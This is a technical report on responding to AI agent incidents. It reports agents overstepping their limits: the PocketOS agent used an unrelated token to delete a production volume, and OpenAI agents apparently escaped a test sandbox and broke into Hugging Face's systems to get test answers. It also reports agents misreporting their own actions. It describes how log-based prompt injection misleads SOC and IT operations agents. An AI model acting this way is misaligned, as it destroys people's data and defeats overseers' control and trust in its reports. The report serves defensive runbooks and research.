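On 24 April 2026, an agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for reservations, payments and vehicle tracking. The company's founder, Jer Crane, published *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing* the next day. According to Crane, the agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.6, and it was working on a routine task in staging, the environment where developers test changes.

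The agent ran into a credential mismatch and tried to fix it by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company's infrastructure provider. It searched for a token that Railway would accept and found one in a file unrelated to the task. PocketOS had created the token to add and remove web domains. Railway's API, the interface other software uses to send it commands, also accepted the token for deleting volumes and did not require confirmation. The deletion took nine seconds.

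Railway stored the volume's backups on the volume itself, so they appeared to be gone too. Crane alerted Railway's chief executive on X within ten minutes, but 30 hours later the company still could not say whether it could recover the data. By then it was Saturday, and people were arriving to collect cars from businesses that had no record of their bookings. PocketOS restored a three-month-old backup and helped its clients rebuild the missing reservations from payment histories, calendars and confirmation emails.

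On 27 April Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). In *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Railway employee Abdelwahab explained that the company keeps "disaster backups" at another site for every customer, including those who never configure backups. The agent's API call had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in Railway's dashboard.

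Railway's dashboard already held deleted volumes for 48 hours before erasing them, and the company extended this delay to the API. According to Railway's *Undoable volume deletes* (2026), the aim is to stop "a runaway script or an overeager agent" from wiping out data with one request.

Crane says every Railway token had full permissions. Abdelwahab disagrees, saying narrower tokens existed, including some for a single project or environment, but concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it too much access. A token limited to staging would probably have prevented this deletion. But the limits Abdelwahab describes for ordinary tokens restrict where a token works, not what it can do there, so a token created to manage live domains might still have been able to delete a live volume.

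### How the two cases compare

Replit's platform gave its agent access to the live database, while the Cursor agent found a token that nobody had meant it to use. A review of the access PocketOS intended to grant would have missed that token. In both cases, the rule against destructive actions was text in the model's input, and no software enforced it. Both deletions arguably count as control incidents.

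In both incidents, the first information about recovery was also wrong. Replit's agent wrote that no earlier version survived, and Railway's dashboard showed backups as unavailable when they still existed. A team that believed either message might have stopped looking for a way to recover the data. But other companies can't count on a hidden copy. According to Tom's Hardware's *Unsupervised AI agent reportedly deletes TV show's entire edit weeks before release*, an agent with access to a production server reportedly wiped a finished TV season, and the show could not air.

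### An agent's explanation is a lead

After the deletion, Crane asked the agent why it had done it. The reply listed several safety rules. According to the reply, the agent had violated all of them and had guessed, without checking, that the deletion would affect only staging. Crane presents this as a confession and describes it as "the agent on the record, in writing".

When someone asks an agent to explain a deletion, the language model answers from whatever is in its input at that point. If the input includes its earlier tool calls, the agent can often list them correctly. The input does not include the computation that led to the deletion, so any reasons the agent gives are a reconstruction. Even the reasoning a model writes before answering can omit what drove the answer, according to earlier research cited in *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026).

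The rule on destructive commands that the agent quoted in its PocketOS reply concerns git, a tool for tracking versions of code. Deleting a cloud volume is not a git command, but the agent still treated the deletion as a violation. The gap in the rule is more useful to an investigator than the agent's admission.

Agents also misstate what they did. *Babysitting AI Agents* (2026) classified 679 user-reported failures, or 10.3%, as agents misdescribing their own actions. *An Evaluation of Data Leakage Risks in Tool-Using LLM Agents* (2026) describes an agent that, in a test of online booking, reported a payment confirmation the website had never shown. The agent then created real calendar entries from reservation details it had never seen.

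*Characterizing LLM Agent Behaviors in Module Shadowing Environments* (2026) compared coding agents' final reports with independent logs. Thirteen reports mentioned the security problem the researchers had planted. In three of these, the agent said the harmful code had not run, although the logs recorded 2, 6 and 19 runs. In some trials the agent had also deleted or overwritten the file that marked a run, so an investigator who looked only at the final disk state could have missed the run.

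These studies used complaints and difficult tests, so their figures are not error rates for everyday work. They do show that a confident report can contradict the log. Asking the agent to be more careful may not help. In *The Agent Knew* (2026), a reminder to check the report against the actions executed increased the number of false reports.

Training may make an agent's account of its own actions a better lead. OpenAI has trained a model to produce a separate "confession" about how it carried out a task, and the model admits bad behaviour most of the time, according to an MIT Technology Review report excerpted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Has Trained Its LLM To Confess To Bad Behavior*. A company deciding whether its data is gone would still need firmer evidence.

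Investigators can turn an agent's explanation into a list of things to check. At PocketOS, the agent trace should show whether the agent looked up which environment the volume belonged to and whether it opened Railway's documentation. In Lemkin's case, SaaStr says the agent "panicked" when its database queries came back empty. The database log can show whether the queries returned nothing just before the deletion, though no log can confirm panic. If the queries did return nothing, engineers should look for a broken connection or a faulty query.

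### A runbook for failures with no attacker

Good triggers for this runbook are a destructive call that the task did not require, a sudden drop in the number of records, or a user complaint. The trigger can't depend on signs of intrusion, because Railway's API handled the PocketOS deletion like any other authenticated request. The on-call analyst declares an incident without waiting to learn whether there was an attacker. Someone should still search the trace for injected text and check whether anyone used the agent's token from another machine.

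The on-call engineer stops the agent from outside the conversation by ending its process, cancelling queued jobs and stopping any other agents it started, because a typed instruction may fail. Crane cites a December 2025 case in which a Cursor user typed "DO NOT RUN ANYTHING", and the agent acknowledged the message and then ran more commands. Abdelwahab observes that agents tend to carry on after a mistake and can make it worse, so the engineer should not ask the same agent to repair the damage.

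An administrator then freezes every credential the agent could have reached, including those the company never gave it. Revoking only the keys PocketOS had issued to its agent would have left the domain token working. Responders search the machine for other tokens and record each one's permissions before revoking it. The people who will restore the data need separate credentials, or the freeze will lock them out too.

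Meanwhile, someone has to find out how long the deleted data will remain recoverable. If the provider waits 48 hours before erasing it permanently, data deleted on Friday afternoon is gone by Sunday afternoon. The runbook should therefore list the provider's emergency contact and name someone who can authorise a restore at the weekend. That person should also ask whether the provider has copies the customer can't see. Until the provider answers, the team should assume the data may still be recoverable and keep anything from overwriting the old storage.

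An investigator builds a timeline from records the agent could not edit, such as the provider's API log and the database log, and compares it with the agent's trace. The team has to export the trace before any rollback, because a rollback could remove evidence. According to the passage The Stack quotes from Replit's guide, a rollback reverts the conversation with the agent as well as the database.

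The team also lists everything the agent changed. For each change, it notes whether an action can reverse it, who may perform that action, what it would cost and when it will no longer be possible. It's better to collect these details before an incident. Tools that use the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting agents to software, can carry labels such as "read-only" or "destructive". But *Can You Undo It?* (2026) notes that the labels don't directly give any of those four details, and the company shouldn't trust them unless it trusts their source. Some effects can't be reversed. If an agent publishes a confidential file, restoring the company's copy doesn't undo the disclosure.

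Restoring data can also leave systems with conflicting records. PocketOS's old backup lacked customers who had signed up in the previous three months, but the payment company Stripe was still billing them. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) reviewed several recovery systems for agents and found that none removes the need to reconcile effects that have already reached outside services. An agent restored to a state saved before it sent a payment may also send the payment again.

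Responders should restore into a separate copy first and check it against figures from outside the damaged system. Lemkin's team, for instance, could check that the copy contained 1,206 executives. A business that has to reopen with an old backup, as PocketOS did, should keep everything staff enter afterwards, since it will need to merge those entries with any newer data recovered later.

Responders also have to deal with the agent, because a rollback may erase its record of the mistake, and it could then try the same action again. *AgentRewind* (2026) addresses this by restoring the agent and its environment together while keeping information from the previous attempts.

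### Permissions, instructions or model

Once the data is safe, the team has to decide what to repair.

| Possible fault | Test | Repair |
|---|---|---|
| Permissions | Could the agent's credentials perform the action, and did the task need it? | Narrow the token, separate the databases, delay deletions |
| Instructions | Was the rule in the model's input at the time, and did it cover this action? | Rewrite the rule and enforce it in software |
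| Model | Does an isolated copy with a clear rule and correct information still break it? | Change the model or give it less risky tasks |

The answer to more than one of these questions can be yes. Lemkin's instructions were clear, so the evidence there points to permissions and the model. At PocketOS, the quoted rule on destructive commands also had a gap. Permissions are the best place to start in both cases, because engineers can verify that a token can no longer delete volumes without knowing why the model tried to. Crane took a similar view of the written rules given to models: "System prompts are advisory, not enforcing."

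A fault in the model is the hardest to establish. As with injections, a single re-run without the failure proves little. *Why Did My Model Do That?*, a paper on diagnosing unexplained model behaviour, uses open-weight models because they allow more kinds of investigation than a closed model's API. A customer in PocketOS's position, using a closed model through another company's tool, can do little more than repeat the run and vary the input.

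The diagnosis may therefore take weeks. Brennen advises companies to write a short-term containment plan for every AI system before deployment, stating what to do with the system while the diagnosis is under way. The plan for a coding agent could let it make proposals and work on a test database, but block its access to production. The permanent repair can then follow in stages, as after an injection.

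### How little research covers repair

Most research on protecting agents is about preventing or detecting attacks rather than recovering from them. *Agents of Chaos* (Truong-Le, Bennoui and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 98 sources on attacks against agents and identified 452 safeguards. Of these, 247 were preventive, 141 detected attacks and 48 contained them. Only 14 were corrective, such as cleaning a poisoned memory or reversing a software change, and 2 were for recovery, a category that includes revocation, notifying people affected and incident response procedures.

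The exact numbers are uncertain. Two coders who independently classified the same safeguards by type agreed on 69%, and a third person or process settled the differences. The review also excluded ordinary model errors, so it would not have counted a safeguard designed only for cases like Replit's. Still, 16 out of 452 is a small enough share that it would remain small even with moderate misclassification. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with lasting memory, found rollback in 27 of 435 works and no measurement of recovery.

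### AIR: incident response inside the agent's loop

One system does attempt the whole sequence. Xiao, Sun and Chen (2026), in *AIR*, built detection, containment, recovery and prevention into the agent's own cycle of tool calls. A developer writes rules with three parts. The trigger names a tool, the check describes an incident in ordinary language, and the remedy states what to do about it. A rule for a deletion like the one at PocketOS could look like this:

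```text
rule @unrequested_volume_deletion
trigger shell
check
a storage volume outside the task
has been scheduled for deletion.
remediate
cancel the scheduled deletion,
then confirm that the volume is readable.
end
```

After each tool call, AIR selects the rules whose trigger matches the tool. The trigger here is the command-line shell, because the PocketOS agent used it to send its request to Railway. A rule with only a dedicated Railway tool as its trigger would not have been triggered. The agent inspects its environment and recent history to decide whether the rule's check is true. If so, it carries out the remedy with its own tools and abandons the original task. AIR then has the agent write a second rule that blocks similar plans before any tool runs.

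Xiao and colleagues tested three types of agent, all using OpenAI's GPT-5. A code agent received 750 risky programming tasks, such as copying sensitive files or installing untrusted software. An agent in a simulated home received 250 tasks with physical hazards, such as pouring coffee on a television. An agent that operates a web browser received 210 tasks involving phishing, fraud and similar risks. Many tasks led to no incident because the agent refused or failed. The table gives totals across the risk categories for the tasks that did lead to an incident.

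| Agent | Incidents | Detected | Repaired | Effective rule against recurrence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code | 567 | 542 (96%) | 122 of the 122 judged repairable | 535 (94%) |
| Simulated home | 143 | 143 (100%) | 134 (94%) | 138 (97%) |
| Browser | 47 | 44 (94%) | 43 (91%) | 43 (91%) |

These rates apply to hazards the developers knew about, since Xiao and colleagues wrote the rules from the test sets' descriptions of the risks. People judged whether each response had succeeded. AIR was worse at detecting some subtle faults in code, such as biased logic, where it caught 22 of 30. The researchers attributed such results to the agent often failing to produce the intended fault, although they had meant to exclude tasks with no incident.

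The experiment gives good evidence for writing the remedy in advance. When Xiao and colleagues removed the remedy from the rules and let the agent devise its own, the share of incidents repaired fell from 92% to 81% in the simulated home and from 98% to 77% in the browser. The agent also took roughly 30% longer to respond. The 98% appears to count only detected incidents, but AIR repaired 91% of all 47 browser incidents, which is still clearly above 77%.

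GPT-5 could also write the rules itself after seeing three examples. Those rules detected 85% to 96% of incidents, depending on the agent. Some were too narrow, covering a metal fork in a microwave but no other metal object, and some included impossible remedies, such as restoring a deleted file. Xiao and colleagues conclude that a person should check the generated rules.

The prevention test ran a sample of tasks three times and kept the new blocking rules between rounds. Incidents fell from 54 to 6 to none in 100 code tasks, from 67 to 5 to 2 in the simulated home, and from 8 to 1 to none in 50 browser tasks. Repeating the same tasks is an easier test than running new ones.

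The rules raised no false alarms on 50 safe household tasks, though the true rate could be as high as about 6%. They also raised none on 35 safe browser tasks, but the agent completed only 8 of those. Xiao and colleagues report no equivalent test for the code agent, the type most likely to work on a company's databases. They counted safe actions that AIR mistook for incidents, not legitimate plans that the new rules blocked.

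AIR also takes time. Deciding that an incident had occurred took 7 to 12 seconds on average, the repair took 11 to 26, and writing the new rule took 36 to 94. Safe tasks took about 40% longer with AIR in both settings where the researchers measured them.

### What AIR cannot undo

AIR's checks start after a tool call has finished, so the PocketOS deletion, which took nine seconds, would have been over before the check began. In the experiment, the code agent deleted sensitive files in 8 tasks. AIR detected all 8 deletions and wrote an effective rule to prevent each from happening again, but it did not restore the files.

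Xiao and colleagues marked repair as inapplicable in 18 of the 25 categories of code task. These categories account for 445 of the 567 incidents, or 78%, and deletion is a small part of them. Some of these incidents have permanent effects, such as posting a sensitive file online. Others seem repairable, such as writing a program with a badly chosen random seed, which an engineer could rewrite. The code agent's perfect repair score therefore covers only about a fifth of its incidents.

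Some of AIR's remedies would also hinder an investigation. In one example, the browser agent opens a phishing email and the rule requires it to delete the message. A SOC would want the email as evidence, so moving it to quarantine would be safer.

AIR's most serious weakness is that the same agent causes the incident, judges whether it happened and repairs it. If the agent wrongly believes that a volume belongs to staging, it may make the same mistake when it checks for an incident. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that AIR depends on how well the agent reasons, and suggest passing uncertain cases to a person. This works only if the agent's confidence reliably indicates whether it is right. The agent also needs working credentials to make the repair, at a time when the on-call engineer would want to freeze them.

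For a production database, AIR would be more useful alongside Railway's 48-hour delay, because a rule could cancel the deletion in seconds, before any data is lost. The company could have a separate program read the provider's log and cancel the deletion with its own narrowly limited token, while the agent's credentials stay frozen. The program would then page the on-call engineer, who would have the rest of the 48 hours to find out whether anyone wanted the volume deleted.

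## When the security team's own agents are the target

A SOC needs reliable alerts to deal with a hijacked or faulty agent. Many SOCs now let AI agents decide which alerts people see. Those agents read logs, emails and file names that attackers can write, so an attacker who misleads an agent can hide an intrusion from the people who would respond.

### What the agents do without approval

Companies want agents in the SOC mainly because people can't read every alert. Fuchs (2026) says in *AI-Human Collaboration in Modern SOCs* that an enterprise gets more than 3,000 alerts a day and that many organisations never investigate nearly half of them.

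Microsoft's Security Alert Triage Agent starts work whenever a supported alert arrives. It gathers evidence, decides whether the alert is a real attack and records its reasons. It leaves the incident open for an analyst if it judges the attack to be real, and closes the alert without human approval if it judges it to be a false alarm. The agent handles emails that employees report as suspicious, and Microsoft is previewing it for some cloud and identity alerts. Its required permissions are read-only, except for the permission to manage alerts.

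Google has a similar agent. Google Cloud's *Triage alerts with the Triage Agent* says it runs its own searches, gives a verdict and explains it. Other software can then act on the verdict. In an example from Google Cloud's *Triage and respond to cases*, a high-confidence verdict prompts an automated runbook to isolate a machine from the network. By the time an analyst opens the case, the isolation is "pending approval or completed". *Google Cloud on the road to autonomous SecOps* (Mitchell, 2026) describes another Google agent that looks for threats the customer's detection rules would miss, then writes and installs new rules automatically.

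| Action | Approval, as the vendors describe it | How a mistake comes to light |
|---|---|---|
| Close an alert | None | Often not until the attack does visible damage |
| Isolate a machine | Before or after the action | Someone loses their connection and complains |
| Install a detection rule | None | The number of alerts changes, or an attack gets past |

Closing an alert looks like the mildest of these powers, but a wrongful closure is the hardest mistake to notice.

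Many security teams use AI without a defined workflow for it. *2026 SANS SOC Survey Insights* (Crowley, 2026) found that 79% of respondents used AI or machine-learning tools, but only 36% had built them into a defined workflow. Swimlane's *A SOC Leader's Guide to the 2026 SANS AI Survey* reports that in a separate SANS survey, adoption of automated incident response had reached 39%, and 63% of respondents reported significant shortcomings in AI's ability to detect or respond to threats.

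### Accuracy on honest logs

Google says its triage agent processed more than five million alerts in a year, SiliconANGLE (2026) reported, but that figure measures volume rather than accuracy. Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) ran probably the most realistic independent test of accuracy in *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*. They replayed four days of recorded logs through a working SIEM and gave agents 1,247 alerts, of which 225 belonged to an attack. Each agent started with a single alert and had to search the logs for evidence.

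Five common agent designs, all running OpenAI's GPT-4.1, missed between 40.4% and 70.2% of the attack alerts. Many of these misses followed searches that found nothing. One design closed 98.6% of attack alerts when its searches returned no records, compared with 30.3% when at least one search returned something. An empty result shows only that one query had no matches, but the agents tended to treat it as a reason to close the alert. Asking an agent to review its own decision led to more errors. In one design, the review changed 16 decisions from wrong to right and 79 from right to wrong.

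Tsegai and colleagues then built a system in which one agent proposes a verdict, another challenges it and a third decides. The system requires more evidence to close an alert than to pass it to a person. It missed 3.1% of the attack alerts and sent 18.4% of all alerts to analysts. But 220 of the 225 attack alerts came from two noisy kinds of scanning, and the system missed four of the five from other stages of the attack. Five alerts are too few to give a reliable miss rate, though a SOC would care about those stages at least as much as scanning. In a second scenario with a wider range of attacks, the system caught 19 of 20.

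Agents do better when someone hands them the evidence. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 sorted 97% to 98% of alerts correctly, Claude Sonnet 4.5 89% to 96%, and the small model GPT-4o-mini only 51% to 75%. One of the paper's two test sets contained just five real attacks, and GPT-5 and Claude each missed one. Tsegai and colleagues used a different model, so having to search for evidence doesn't explain the whole gap between the studies.

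### Logs that attackers can write

A web server records the address a visitor requests, and a login page may record the username someone types. The visitor chooses both, so an outsider can plant an indirect prompt injection in a company's logs without breaking in. A SOC can't simply keep its agents away from the hostile text, because it is part of the evidence they have to examine. Seymour's *Poisoning the SOC* lists what an attacker could gain: suppressed detections, decoy investigations, an agent that can't reach any conclusion, and tool calls of the attacker's choosing.

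*When AIOps Become "AI Oops"* (Pasquini, Kornaropoulos and colleagues, August 2025) showed how well an attack through system logs can work against agents that diagnose and repair faults in computer systems. These are IT operations agents, not security agents, but they read similar records and can run commands. The attacker first sends requests that cause errors. The system logs the errors together with the attacker's text, which gives a false explanation of the fault and suggests a harmful repair. The repair might be to install software from the attacker's source, return to a vulnerable version, or weaken a security setting.

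Pasquini and colleagues tested two agent designs with two models on three simulated applications, using three kinds of harmful repair. They ran each of the 36 combinations five times. The attack succeeded in about 90% of the 180 trials, meaning that the agent proposed a repair that matched the attacker's. A separate model judged whether the repairs matched, and the researchers found no errors in the 20 judgements they checked by hand. The attack succeeded in 84% of trials with GPT-4.1, the newer model, and 96% with GPT-4o.

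Ordinary injections, which tell the model to drop its task, all failed in the same setting. The agent recognised the text as malicious in just over half of those attempts. The successful text read like a diagnosis and contained no command to drop the task, so it fitted the job the agent was already doing. It also evaded several commercial and research injection filters.

Studies from 2026 found similar weaknesses in models that read security logs. In *Poisoning the Watchtower*, Pandey and Bhujang (2026) tested GPT-4o-mini in 48 combinations of attack, defence and task. Without defences, false claims of authority led the model to label 68% of malicious entries benign. It was more vulnerable when writing summaries, where one type of attack succeeded 96% of the time. The model usually left the attack out of those summaries or played it down rather than calling the entry benign, so a check for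 wrong labels would have missed nearly all of these failures. The strongest defence cut the average success rate across all attacks and tasks from 26.6% to 11.8%.

The problem also affects models other than GPT-4o-mini, which is small and old. In *Context Contamination in LLM Analysis of Network Security Logs*, Karanjai, Lu and colleagues (2026) achieved an average attack success rate of 83.4% on three production models. Layered defences cut that rate by about 90%, to 8.4%. IANS Research's *'Ghostjacking' Shows How Attackers Can Turn Trusted Data Into AI Commands* (2026) reports that researchers from the startup Tenet demonstrated a related attack in August 2026, using logs and alerts from Cloudflare, Datadog and Sentry.

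Pasquini and colleagues also built a defence that finds the parts of each record an outsider can write and sanitises them before the agent reads the record. In their tests, it blocked the attacks without making the agent worse at its work, because an engineer repairing a fault seldom needs that text. A security analyst often does need it, since the address a visitor requested may be the only sign of an attempted break-in. A SOC could still hide such text from any agent that can close alerts or change defences, and have a person, or a tool without those powers, read it instead.

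### CISA's exercise in June 2024

In June 2024, a year before the study of IT operations agents appeared, CISA held the federal government's first tabletop exercise with private companies on AI security incidents. In a tabletop exercise, participants talk through an invented incident without touching real systems. The scenario included AI defence agents that filtered email. More than 50 AI experts from agencies and companies took part in the four-hour exercise at a Microsoft site in Reston, Virginia.

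An email filter is a good choice for such an exercise because it constantly processes text from strangers and controls which messages employees see. If responders suspect the filter is compromised, switching it off lets phishing emails through, but leaving it on may let the attacker choose which messages employees receive.

Participants mainly discussed how government and industry would coordinate their response. CISA used this discussion and a second exercise, hosted by Scale AI, to refine its *AI Security Incident Collaboration Playbook*. The playbook covers cooperation between organisations, so each SOC still has to decide how to handle its own agent. A company could reuse the scenario to work out who can restrict the filter at three in the morning, what will sort the mail until it returns, and how to find the messages it wrongly let through.

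### The runbook for a suspect SOC agent

One missed attack is weak evidence that someone manipulated the agent, since even the best system in the October 2026 test missed some. Better triggers for this runbook are a sudden rise in the share of alerts the agent closes, or an explanation in which the agent repeats a claim found only in text an outsider wrote. A SOC can also plant harmless test alerts that the agent should always pass to a person, and open the runbook if the agent closes one.

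1. Switch the agent to read-only. The on-call analyst pauses it or withdraws its permission to change alerts, then stops any automated runbook that acts on its verdicts and cancels actions still waiting. The team shouldn't delete the agent. Removing Microsoft's agent also deletes the feedback analysts have given it, which may be evidence.
2. Return its queue to people. The SOC lead assigns the new alerts and decides which low-risk ones can wait.
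3. Re-examine the alerts it closed. Responders begin with the earliest sign of hostile text. If they can't date that, they go back to the last time people checked a sample of the agent's closures and found them sound.
4. Reverse its actions. Responders list every machine it isolated, account it disabled and detection rule it changed. They restore the rules first, because a weakened rule can hide a new attack.
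5. Investigate with separate tools. These should use neither the agent's model nor the text it read.

Only an account with the Security Administrator role can pause Microsoft's agent. An on-call analyst without that role can watch the agent close alerts but can't stop it, so the analyst's company has to arrange access or name someone reachable who has it.

Handing the alert queue back to people can also give the team more work than it had before it adopted the agent. Microsoft's agent ignores alerts that an automatic rule has already closed, so its setup switches off the built-in rules that would close the alert types the agent handles. When the agent stops, those alerts go to people. Switching the rules back on would shorten the queue, but the team should first check which alerts the rules would close.

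The agent may have been right to isolate a machine, so somebody should examine the machine before reconnecting it. Microsoft's agent can store lessons from analysts' feedback on email alerts and apply them to later cases. If a misleading verdict led an analyst to give incorrect feedback, restarting the agent wouldn't remove the resulting lesson. An administrator can reject such lessons, but only one at a time.

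The separate investigation is the easiest step to get wrong. A second agent with the same model may be misled by the same text, and one with a different model still receives that text if it reads the same log. In Tsegai and colleagues' second scenario, the one missed attack got past all three agents because they shared the same incomplete evidence. Investigators should instead query the original records on the firewall, mail server or affected machine, and rely where possible on facts the attacker didn't write, such as the time of a connection or the amount of data sent. They can still use AI to work through large volumes of records, as Hugging Face did after the July 2026 intrusion, as long as the AI can't take any action and people check its findings against the original records.

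### How long the review takes

Suppose a company's agent handles 400 alerts a day and closes 90% of them. Responders find hostile text in a log from five days ago. The agent has closed 1,800 alerts since then.

Rereading them all takes 150 hours at five minutes each. Six analysts working six hours a day have 36 hours between them, but they now also have to handle the agent's 400 new alerts a day, which take more than 33 hours. That leaves less than three hours a day for the review, so clearing the backlog would take eight weeks. If the company can borrow six more analysts, perhaps from a contractor, the review takes about four days.

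Four days is still a long time to leave an intruder undisturbed, so the order matters.

| Closed alerts | Number | Hours |
|---|---|---|
| On critical systems, or linked to the hostile text by address, account or sender | 120 | 10 |
| Closed after searches that found nothing | 360 | 30 |
| Random sample of the other 1,320 | 300 | 25 |

These 780 alerts take 65 hours to review, or less than two days for the enlarged team. The numbers in each group are assumptions, but Tsegai and colleagues' results support giving priority to alerts closed after empty searches. In their tests, 211 of the 1,148 alerts that agents closed after finding no records belonged to the attack. A normal SOC would find a much lower share, because attacks made up an unusually large part of the test. Agents had found records in nearly two-thirds of the missed attacks, so the team can't stop after the second group.

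If the random sample contains no missed attacks, as many as 11 could plausibly remain among the 1,020 alerts that nobody reread. If there were 12, a sample of 300 would have a less than 5% chance of missing them all. If the sample contains even one missed attack, the team should read the rest of the alerts. The team should probably read them eventually even if it contains none, since an attacker may need only one closed alert to succeed.

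A separate AI system could help rank the remaining alerts. The three-agent system took 12.7 seconds and cost about 11 cents per alert, or under seven hours and about $200 for all 1,800. The team shouldn't use its verdicts to close any alerts again, because the system may be reading the same hostile text.

Regular audits would also help in a case like this. If people check a random sample of the agent's closures every week, a team that can't tell when the manipulation began has a recent date to go back to. Without that date, it might have to reread months of alerts.

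### When a person should approve

Waiting for a person to approve a response gives an attacker time. According to SiliconANGLE, Google's *M-Trends 2026* report found that the time between an initial intrusion and its handoff to another attacker fell from eight hours to 22 seconds in three years. An analyst who approves an isolation after ten minutes is too late to prevent that handoff, although the second attacker still needs time to do damage.

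A company can compare the cost of waiting with the cost of a wrongful action. Let *p* be the probability that the attack is real, *D* the extra damage if the company waits for approval, and *W* the cost of isolating a healthy machine. Automatic isolation is worthwhile when *p* × *D* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *W*, which is the same as:

*p* > *W* / (*W* + *D*)

Suppose wrongly isolating a laptop costs $200 in lost work, and waiting during a real attack costs $5,000. The agent should then act alone if the chance of an attack is at least 4%. For a payment server, a wrongful isolation might cost $50,000 and a delay $20,000, which raises the threshold to 71%.

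The weak point in this calculation is *p*, which a company will probably estimate from the agent's record on ordinary alerts. An attacker who can write to the logs can choose when the agent is wrong. An agent that is right 95% of the time on logs nobody has tampered with could still isolate the payment server because someone planted false evidence that it was compromised. The company should therefore exclude machines it can't operate without from automatic isolation, even if the agent's measured accuracy is above the threshold. It can also cap the number of isolations per hour, so that a manipulated agent can't disconnect a whole office before anyone intervenes.

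The company can apply the same reasoning to closures. An agent that wrongly closes a report about a newsletter does little harm. But a person should review an alert about a new administrator account even when the agent is confident, because wrongly closing it may hide an intrusion for weeks. Google Cloud's *Reinventing the SOC with Agentic AI* describes a SOC in which agents run whole investigations while people make the final decisions. An agent that closes alerts without human review makes some of those final decisions itself.

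Approval also protects less than it seems to if the reviewer sees only the agent's report. In the "AI Oops" trials, agents often added true details about the system to the attacker's false diagnosis. In one case, the agent looked up the exact version of the web server and blamed the fault on that version. Pasquini and colleagues expect such details to make a harmful repair more convincing to a reviewer, though they didn't test this on people. The approval screen should show the original log entry next to the agent's recommendation and mark the text that came from outside. The analyst should refuse a repair if the only reason for it is in the marked text.

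## OpenAI's agents inside Hugging Face's systems, July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and its security team uses a language model to sort alerts. In July 2026 the model identified a real intrusion but did not page anyone. The intruders were OpenAI's agents. During an internal test of hacking ability, they escaped their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's production systems, apparently to find the answers to the test.

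Hugging Face responded as it would to any unknown attacker. For OpenAI, the same event was a control incident, because nobody had told the agents to attack another company. The two companies worked out that they were investigating the same event a week after the agents' last recorded action at Hugging Face.

### Two responses on one clock

Hugging Face found that the agents' recorded activity ran from 02:28 UTC on 9 July to 14:14 on 13 July (quoted in Schneier, 2026, *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face*). The table measures both responses from the first recorded action.

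| Stage | Hugging Face | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | Automatic alerts on 11–12 July (2 to 4 days); people probably responding on 13 July (4 days) | Alert on 19 July, 12:03 (10.4 days) |
| Containment | Last recorded action on 13 July, 14:14 (4.5 days) | Starts stopping the tests on 19 July, 17:37 (10.6 days) |
| Attribution | 20 July (11 days) | 20 July (11 days) |
| Public disclosure | 16 July (7 days) | 21 July (12 days) |

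Timing both companies from the same starting point makes Hugging Face look slower than it was, because the agents spent the first two days on other companies' systems. In its technical report, OpenAI dates the first known leak from a Hugging Face machine to 04:38 on 11 July, about two and a half days before the last action. The shared starting point also makes OpenAI look faster than it was, because its staff had seen signs of the same behaviour in May and June.

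### An alert that paged nobody

Hugging Face explains in its *Security incident disclosure* (2026) that its alert-sorting model looks for connections between signals, and that these connections revealed the intrusion. Hatagale adds in *Inside the HuggingFace AI Agent Intrusion (Part 2)* that the system assembled a coherent picture of an attack but did not raise the alert's severity or page the on-call team. SANS, drawing on Hugging Face's debrief for security leaders, reports that this happened over a weekend. Hugging Face wrote on Thursday 16 July that it had detected and responded to the intrusion "earlier this week", so people probably began responding on the Monday.

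Accounts differ on why the severity stayed low. In a separate article, SANS blames detection rules designed for human attackers. The agents worked along several paths at once, and no single event looked serious. noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion* attributes the low severity to a failure to correlate the signals. These explanations call for different fixes. If Hugging Face's own description is right, the system had already connected the signals but had no rule for paging someone about its conclusion.

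More than 11 hours passed between the first leak on Saturday morning and the agents' first command on a Hugging Face machine. If an alert had fired early enough to page an on-call engineer within an hour of the leak, the engineer could have spent most of Saturday closing the way in. By the end of the day, the agents had carried out 7,677 actions, 44% of the total.

Hugging Face has since changed its alerting so that a high-severity signal pages a responder within minutes on any day of the week. The July alert was never rated high severity, so this change would not have helped unless the severity rules changed too. SANS recommends rules for slow attacks in which no single event is critical. A SOC could, for example, page someone when several minor alerts concern the same service account within a few hours, or whenever its triage model classifies activity as a real intrusion. Such rules will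 sometimes page people at night for false alarms. The SOC can estimate how often by running the last three months of alerts through the new rules.

Decoys such as fake credentials are a simpler trigger for paging the on-call responder. A fake credential has no legitimate use, so a single attempt to use it justifies a page. Hugging Face's defenders said they should have had decoys in place. SANS predicts that an agent issuing thousands of commands could trip a decoy in the first hour, and the agents in this incident did collect and try large numbers of credentials.

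### Cutting access, then rebuilding

According to SANS, the team first cut the channel the agents used to send commands, then rotated credentials, rebuilt about a third of the environment and reconstructed a timeline. The agents' last recorded action came after the team cut network access, noze reports. Hugging Face also fixed the flaws that had let the agents in and tightened the rules on what may run on its clusters, the groups of machines behind its services.

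Blocking one address at a time would probably have failed. *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, by skybrian, reproduces the company's observation that the agents switched channels when blocked. They also passed commands through ordinary public websites, so a list of suspicious addresses would not have included those sites. A runbook for an intrusion like this should tell responders to stop all outgoing traffic from the affected machines, then reopen only necessary connections.

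Hugging Face replaced the credentials it knew the agents had reached, then began a wider rotation as a precaution. It also advised its users to replace their access tokens. OpenAI later listed what the agents took, including credentials for Hugging Face's private network, cloud accounts, databases, code repositories and messaging platform, plus dozens of keys for outside services.

Two items on that list affect the order of work. An intruder with access to the messaging platform may be able to read the responders' plans, so the team needs another way to communicate before it does anything else. The agents also obtained a key that Hugging Face's systems used to sign identity tokens. Anyone holding that key can issue valid tokens, so responders have to replace it before they replace the tokens.

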